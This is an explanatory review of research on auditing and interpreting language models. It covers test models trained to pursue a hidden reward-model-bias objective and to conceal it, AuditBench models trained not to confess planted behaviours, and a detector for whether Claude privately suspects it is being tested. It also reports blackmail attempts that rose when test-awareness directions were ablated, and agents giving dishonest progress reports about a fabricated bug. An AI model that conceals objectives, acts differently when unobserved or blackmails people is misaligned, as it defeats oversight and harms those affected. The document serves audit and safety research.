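The study covers four concepts and two fairly small models, and activations at five times the normal maximum may exaggerate the side effects. But the sentences were simple and the labels perfect, so it is a bad sign that good correlations did not predict selective steering even under these easy conditions.

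### A planted objective

Researchers have trained some test models to pursue a hidden objective, which makes testing methods on them more like a real safety audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one such model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. They intended the model to do whatever it believes reward models will score highly.

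The developers know the training data and can observe the model's behaviour, but they can only infer that it has one objective rather than 47 separate habits. The five biases left out of the second stage help test this inference, because habits trained one at a time wouldn't produce them. In its account of a game in which four teams audited the model without knowing the objective, Anthropic describes all 52 biases as behaviours the model had learned, which favours a general objective.

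Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the audit to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the earlier study. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned against 22 reports they graded by hand. The agent's tools included an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Both had been trained on general text without the Oxford documents and read a layer just before the middle of the model.

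According to Anthropic, the agent found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs when it had an NLA but no access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response, and found explanations describing the addition as a known bias of reward models.

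SAEs didn't reliably help, whatever else the agent had access to. They contained features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the Oxford documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that SAEs may work partly as a complicated way to search their own training data.

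NLAs also raised the success rate when the agent could search all of the model's training data. But when the agent could search only the data from the first stage, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agent found in any setting.

Because the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford documents. It might have read only "chocolate" from the activation and filled in the rest from that knowledge. Its output would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the activation represented reward-model bias. The NLAs that read a later layer provide some evidence against this explanation, since they often mentioned specific biases but never the reward-model terms. If they started from the same weights, the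 knowledge in those weights should have been enough for them to connect the biases to reward models too.

The success rate might also be lower in practice because it depends on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose this layer because earlier research on the model had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such research to rely on, and one who read only the later layer would have missed the objective. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

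### Many planted behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or synthetic documents, and trained the models not to confess using one of two methods, which gave 56 models. An agent then audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each audit, it could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

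The agent succeeded about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this above 50% without using the model's internals. Among the tools that did use internals, activation oracles worked best. In one group of models, they improved on conversation for 8 of the 14 behaviours, and raised the success rate for opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. SAEs and the logit lens helped less. Sometimes the agent ignored or misread good evidence from a tool, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the tool missed the behaviour.

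The results also depended on whether the models had learned the behaviour from documents or from conversations. Before training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on 9%. The stronger of the two training methods reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, but the models trained on documents were still much easier to audit.

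Planting a behaviour in a model doesn't always work well. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to meet the preregistered criteria. If a method finds nothing in one of the other six, that result may be correct.

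### Injected concepts and self-report

Researchers can also plant a temporary state in a model and test whether the model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey added vectors for concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. A common way to get a vector for bread, for example, is to subtract the average activation on neutral prompts from the activation on prompts about bread. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported the injection and named the concept, and it never reported an injection when there was none. It succeeded most often at medium strengths, while stronger injections made it talk about the concept without reporting anything unusual.

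A model's ability to name an injected concept is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because adding a "bread" direction near the end of a model makes the word "bread" more likely even if the model hasn't noticed the injection. Detecting that an injection happened is better evidence, but only when compared with the false alarm rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B without chat training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The chat version detected only 10.8% of injections at a low strength, but had no false alarms.

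A single direction that pushes the model towards answering "yes" does not seem to explain all of the detections, because a vector and its opposite could not then both trigger one. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions 23.3% of the time. A push towards "yes" may still contribute, since a single direction accounted for a good part of the variation between concepts.

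A model's denial of an injection is even less reliable than its report of one. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%, probably because chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights denied nearly all injections, even though the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its middle layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

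Researchers disagree about how well models can identify the content of an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the Qwen model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of the 3.17 bits that perfect identification would carry. The model therefore had some access to the content, but not much.

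None of these experiments tests whether models report their ordinary states correctly. An injection is an artificial disturbance, and a model might detect that something is wrong but still be unable to tell whether it believes a user speaks Russian.

### From planted to natural structure

A method that works on planted structure may fail on an ordinary model, where the structure may be weaker, more tangled or stored differently. Minder, Dumas and colleagues give the clearest evidence for this worry in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They compared the activations of 33 models with planted facts, traits or secrets to those of the original models on the first five tokens of unrelated web pages. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of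 numbers, and its average difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An agent that saw such results and could send five prompts identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent with 50 prompts and no such results did so for 39%. But broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The traces also faded when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. When they used equal amounts of unrelated text and original training data, no agent's average grade exceeded the level for naming the topic. Mixing also made the models learn the planted facts less well, so researchers can't always get both a realistic trace and a strong behaviour.

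Success on a planted case therefore shows that a method can work, but not that it will work on a natural one. Failure is stronger evidence against a method if the planted case is easier than the natural one. The SAEs' failure to reveal the hidden objective is informative because the layer was chosen in their favour and the model had been trained intensively on the objective. But planted cases aren't always easier, since AuditBench models were trained in concealment, compiled transformers look unlike anything existing methods were designed for, and synthetic features can be more crowded than real ones. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a failure has to argue that the test was easy in the respects that matter.

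The best way to address this worry is to test methods on a series of cases that come steadily closer to natural models. Researchers can dilute the training that plants a behaviour and report how quickly a method's success declines. They can check that a test model reproduces patterns already known from real models, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did when they found that labelled probes beat SAEs on synthetic data too. They can also try the method on behaviour that nobody planted but that someone else has found by other means.

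Kane and colleagues took this last step. Their method trains a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour in hidden form will pick it up faster. The score is

*R* = (behaviour after training a share of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them).

After success with planted behaviours, they tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. False claims might be easier for any model to learn. A separate experiment addresses this by comparing models on the same behaviour. Gemma3-27B, which is known to express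 distress in long conversations, learned this behaviour with fewer trained weights than two models that don't show it.

These are only two natural behaviours, and Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The approach also requires an independent way to find the right answer. A search through prompts can show that a model makes false claims about code, but not what a direction in its activations represents.

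## Checking an inference when the right answer is unknown

Searching through prompts cannot confirm that a model internally represents a prompt as a likely test without saying so. Psychologists can't look up a person's true extraversion either, so they work out how a good measure of it would behave and check whether their own measure behaves that way.

### Four tests from psychology

Suppose a researcher has a score that is meant to show whether a model takes the user for a native Russian speaker. She can check it in four ways:

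- **Known groups.** The score should be higher on English messages from native Russian speakers than on messages from native English speakers.
- **Manipulation.** The score should fall if the user adds that she speaks only English.
- **Convergence.** The score should agree with other measures of the same property, preferably ones that work differently, such as which country's tax rules the model assumes apply to the user.
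- **Discrimination.** The score should not track things that merely tend to go along with the property. A British historian who writes about Moscow should get a low score.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied ideas like these to 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

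Discriminant tests can catch errors that the others miss. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes attempts to extract a few general capabilities from many benchmark scores. The main "capability" was often a proxy for the model's size. Because larger models do better at most things, such an estimate could easily pass a known-groups test and would agree with other benchmarks. Only comparing the estimate with model size reveals the error.

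Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence if they would fail in different ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they later outweighed a feature for "ends in 92".

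This agreement covers only the arithmetic. The NLA's explanations also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive, but the NLA is their only evidence for that interpretation.

### Predictions fixed in advance

All four tests become weaker if researchers decide what to expect after seeing the results. With enough groups, layers and thresholds to choose from, some result will usually seem to support the inference. Researchers can guard against this through preregistration, which means recording their predictions and scoring rules before collecting the data.

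Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, did this with small networks that solve physics equations. Each network takes a position *x* and a time *t* and outputs a value *u*, and training penalises it when *u* violates the equation. One example is Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid:

*u*ₜ + *uu*ₓ = ν*u*ₓₓ.

The subscripts stand for rates of change. The advection term *uu*ₓ makes waves steeper, and the diffusion term ν*u*ₓₓ smooths them out. Patil and colleagues suspected that a trained network represents the separate terms of its own equation in its hidden layers. After developing their analysis on other equations, they wrote five predictions into the code, stored a timestamped record of it, and only then trained networks on three new equations. They predicted that:

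1. A linear probe would recover every term from the last hidden layer, with an *R*² at least 0.05 above the 95th percentile of 23 null networks. Five of these were untrained and 18 had learned other equations.
2. The terms would become easier to recover between the third and fifth layers, by more than in the null networks.
3. SAE features would follow each term more closely than in the null networks.
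4. Probes would recover the steepness and curvature of the solution better than in the null networks.
5. The size of the solution, |*u*|, would not beat the null networks by the required margin, because any network represents it.

The last prediction is a discriminant test. If |*u*| had also passed, the method would have been finding structure that training didn't produce.

All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual comparisons behind them came out as predicted. For Burgers' equation with a new starting condition, the probe recovered the diffusion term with an *R*² of 0.991, compared with 0.149 for the null networks.

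Preregistration doesn't protect against a rival explanation that nobody thought to include. In a later check, Patil and colleagues tried to predict each term from a simple formula in *x*, *t* and the network's own output. For the advection terms, the formula reached an *R*² of 0.81 to 0.96, so the probes' success there may largely reflect the solution itself. For the diffusion terms, it reached only 0.36 to 0.70, while the probe on the hidden layer reached about 0.99. The case for the diffusion terms is therefore much stronger, although the probe also had more numbers to work with than the formula did.

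Patil and colleagues could calculate the true value of every term from independent solutions of the equations, but nobody can do the same for a language model's beliefs.

### Did Claude suspect a test?

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, so developers want to know when a model recognises a test, even if it doesn't say so. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

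Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated an NLA explanation for each token. An automated grader judged whether each explanation indicated that the model was aware of a test. If at least one of the 50 did, the researchers counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two of them also graded 186 explanations by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%. This agreement shows that the automated grading is consistent with the researchers' reading of the explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations are right about the model.

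They then made three comparisons.

The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of being tested on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never said that it might be in a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was also low for ordinary user traffic, including conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

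The team computed a steering vector by subtracting activations on a matched prompt from activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. Adding this vector at every layer raised the rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also looked at earlier transcripts from nine alignment evaluations, generated with different amounts of the vector subtracted. Six of these had shown almost no awareness of being tested to begin with, but on the other three, subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both the NLA measure and the model's own remarks about being tested.

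For 11 evaluations, the team had Claude rewrite the user's prompts to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

### How firm the 4% is

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% from the coding transcripts as an approximate noise floor. Two calculations, neither from their paper, show how cautiously readers should treat this figure.

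With 2 flagged transcripts out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 13%. An evaluation with a rate of 6% or 10% might therefore be no different from ordinary coding sessions. Crossing the 5% line is weak evidence about any single evaluation, but a rate well above 13% is much more convincing.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of tokens sampled. Suppose 4% of ordinary transcripts trigger a false alarm within 50 tokens, and each token has the same independent chance of triggering one. Then 96% get through 50 tokens without a false alarm, and 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, get through 500, so the method would flag about 34% of them. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, because tokens in one conversation share a subject and their errors are not independent. Anyone who samples more tokens still has to measure the rate again.

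Sampling few tokens also causes the opposite error. The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which the model said it might be in a test in more than 5% of transcripts. Those remarks are the closest thing available to a right answer, and on that test the NLA measure found awareness less often than the model stated it. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If 1% of a response is about being tested, 50 random tokens will miss that part about 60% of the time. But the team also found that explanations of tokens right next to the remark showed no awareness, so denser sampling wouldn't fully solve the problem. A low NLA rate on another evaluation is therefore poor evidence that the model was unaware.

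### Belief or test-like text

The NLA might be detecting that the text looks like a test, even if the model does not represent itself as being tested. Similarly, a teacher can recognise an exam question without thinking she is sitting an exam.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The explanations that counted as aware included "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" and "Consistent with swebench task format", which both describe a kind of text and refer to public benchmarks. The two flagged coding transcripts contained a lot of talk about evaluations but were not evaluations themselves, and flagging them is a mistake one would expect from a detector of test-like text.

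Most of the comparisons can't distinguish between the two explanations. Both predict a difference between evaluations and ordinary conversations, because evaluations contain more test-like text. Both also predict a drop after the realism edits, which remove test-like wording. The harmful user traffic does rule out a simpler alternative, that the NLA mistakes any menacing conversation for a safety test.

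Steering is more informative because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the vector came from a prompt that mentions testing, and the researchers added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The NLA may simply have described what they added, much as the NLA for Qwen3-8B detected concepts that researchers had inserted. Subtracting the vector also reduced mentions of being tested in the model's own output, which is more telling because it ties the vector to the model's judgement of its situation.

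Evidence from behaviour would be better still. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a behavioural experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a version of the blackmail scenario. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the Jacobian-lens directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". The share of responses in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without the ablation and in 13 with it.

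This suggests that the model treated the scenario as unreal and acted on that belief, which goes beyond recognising a type of text. But a direction for "fake" or "sham" could also contribute to a general disapproval of dishonesty, and weakening that disapproval might make blackmail more likely too. Ablating 28 directions for other morally loaded words would help separate these two explanations. The experiment also used a different model and readout, in a scenario where the model usually voiced its suspicion. It makes silent suspicion in Opus 4.6 more plausible, but it doesn't validate the NLA's reports of it.

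A stronger check would keep the test-like text but vary whether the model itself is being tested. In one version, the user asks the model a benchmark question. In the other, she pastes the same question and asks the model to check it for mistakes before her company uses it to test a different system. If the explanations mention a test equally often in both versions, they probably reflect the text rather than a belief by the model that it is being tested.

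### Why the result gives a direction and not a level

A measure is calibrated if its values can be taken literally. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains on about 20% of those days. The NLA measure isn't calibrated, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in an evaluation 20% of the time. They call the rule of counting any one of 50 tokens arbitrary, and a different number of tokens would give different rates. To calibrate the measure, they would need transcripts in which they already knew what the model believed.

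They recommend using it to compare evaluations or conditions. Comparing one evaluation before and after an edit is safer than comparing different evaluations. If one evaluation produces much longer responses than another, a brief moment of suspicion is easier to miss in the longer ones, so that evaluation will appear to arouse less suspicion than it does.

Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would give a second measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA for two reasons. The question might lead the model to combine clues it had not combined while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. Those are good reasons not to rely on the question alone. But an NLA would probably not go wrong in the same ways, so agreement between the two would be useful evidence.

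### The claim of a global workspace

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain contains many specialised processors that work largely independently. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues claimed that Claude models have something similar. Their candidate for this workspace is the J-space, the part of an activation that a few Jacobian-lens vectors can account for.

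This is a claim about function, so we can derive predictions from it. Gurnee and colleagues chose the vectors only by their average effect on what the model might output. They then tested whether the same vectors had the other properties of a workspace, which selecting them this way did not guarantee.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Have the model silently choose a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" (and likewise for other categories) | The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
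| Control | Tell the model to think about something while it copies an unrelated sentence | The concept often appeared in the readout, and almost never did without the instruction |
| Reasoning | Swap an unspoken intermediate step in a two-step question | The answer changed to match in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model |
| General use | Swap one country, month, animal or number for another in several different questions | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
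| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish text | Answers about the language changed, but the model still continued the text in Spanish |

The result of the report test is the least surprising, because the method selects vectors that affect what the model says. The evidence on reasoning is more impressive. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed this to 6. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the step to find the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" vector might have partly encoded "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly.

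Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values, the remainder's effect fell to 6%, so most of its influence had also passed through the J-space.

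The evidence for control is weaker than the table suggests. In a follow-up, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the J-space almost as often as an instruction to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference. Only describing the concept as irrelevant to the task clearly reduced its presence. Much of the apparent control may therefore be priming. The swaps for general use failed about half the time, even at double strength. Most of these failures occurred where the concept had been only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, as with number words.

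### Removing the workspace

If flexible reasoning depends on the J-space and routine processing doesn't, removing the J-space should impair only flexible reasoning. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any tokens the model was about to write, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the answer.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answered almost all of the two-step questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the widest band of layers was ablated. Its scores on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Its summaries, translations and trivia answers became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

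The tasks that survived the ablation also let the model pick from a few options or copy from the text, while those that suffered mostly required it to come up with its own words. Removing directions tied to words might harm that ability whether or not the model has a workspace. But contrary to this explanation, the ablation harmed performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, even though writing the steps takes far more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace what the model would otherwise hold in the J-space.

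A more basic difficulty is deciding which tasks are "automatic". The paper suggests that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but then no ablation could contradict the theory. It also acknowledges that its authors can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space. In a fair test, people who don't know the results would first sort the tasks into automatic and non-automatic, similar to preregistration.

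One of their experiments tested a riskier prediction. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change how it acts when nobody asks. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on ethical principles when interrupted in the middle of a task. They then tested it without asking it to reflect, in situations where an agent had made up a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Ablating the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25.

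A second test, with deceptive role-play, gave less clear results. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablation raised it only to 0.23. Ablation also raised the original model's score, to 0.48, so some of its effect was unrelated to the training.

### Objections from neuroscience

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the J-space with the workspace in the brain. They are not neutral judges, because they helped develop global workspace theory and welcome the finding as a landmark. But they also list several ways the J-space differs from the brain's workspace, and they proposed tests that the Anthropic team then ran.

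In the brain, information seems to enter the workspace all at once or not at all, which is called ignition. One objection was that the first draft of the paper had not shown this for Claude. Dehaene and Naccache suggested using stimuli of graded strength, so the team blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other.

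The theory predicts this switch, but it appeared in the activation as a whole, and the J-space part differed only in becoming sharp somewhat sooner. Middle layers may therefore generally settle on one interpretation, in which case the switch is weak evidence for a workspace in particular.

Comparing the capacity of the model's J-space with that of human working memory means little until someone justifies a choice of what to count. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, whereas most estimates for human working memory are around three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of these vectors were facets of a single idea. In a later analysis, the model read lists of unrelated words, and only about six of the words were present in the J-space at a time across all the workspace layers combined, or one to two in any single layer.

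The architecture differs too. Under the theory, a workspace has dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The brain can also sustain a thought through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of dedicated units largely unimportant for function but the missing loops a key difference, though successive layers and the text the model writes may partly make up for them. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude reproduces the full architecture. It is partly a matter of definition how much of it a system needs to be called a "global workspace", and the experiments on reasoning would be just as informative under a more modest name.

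Another test came from research on deliberate control. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the concept, in this case France, or something else of the same kind. Ablating the vector for "France" in the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name something else. If the vector only made the model more likely to say "France", removing it should have made the word easier to avoid. The result suggests that the model needs to represent the concept to avoid naming it.
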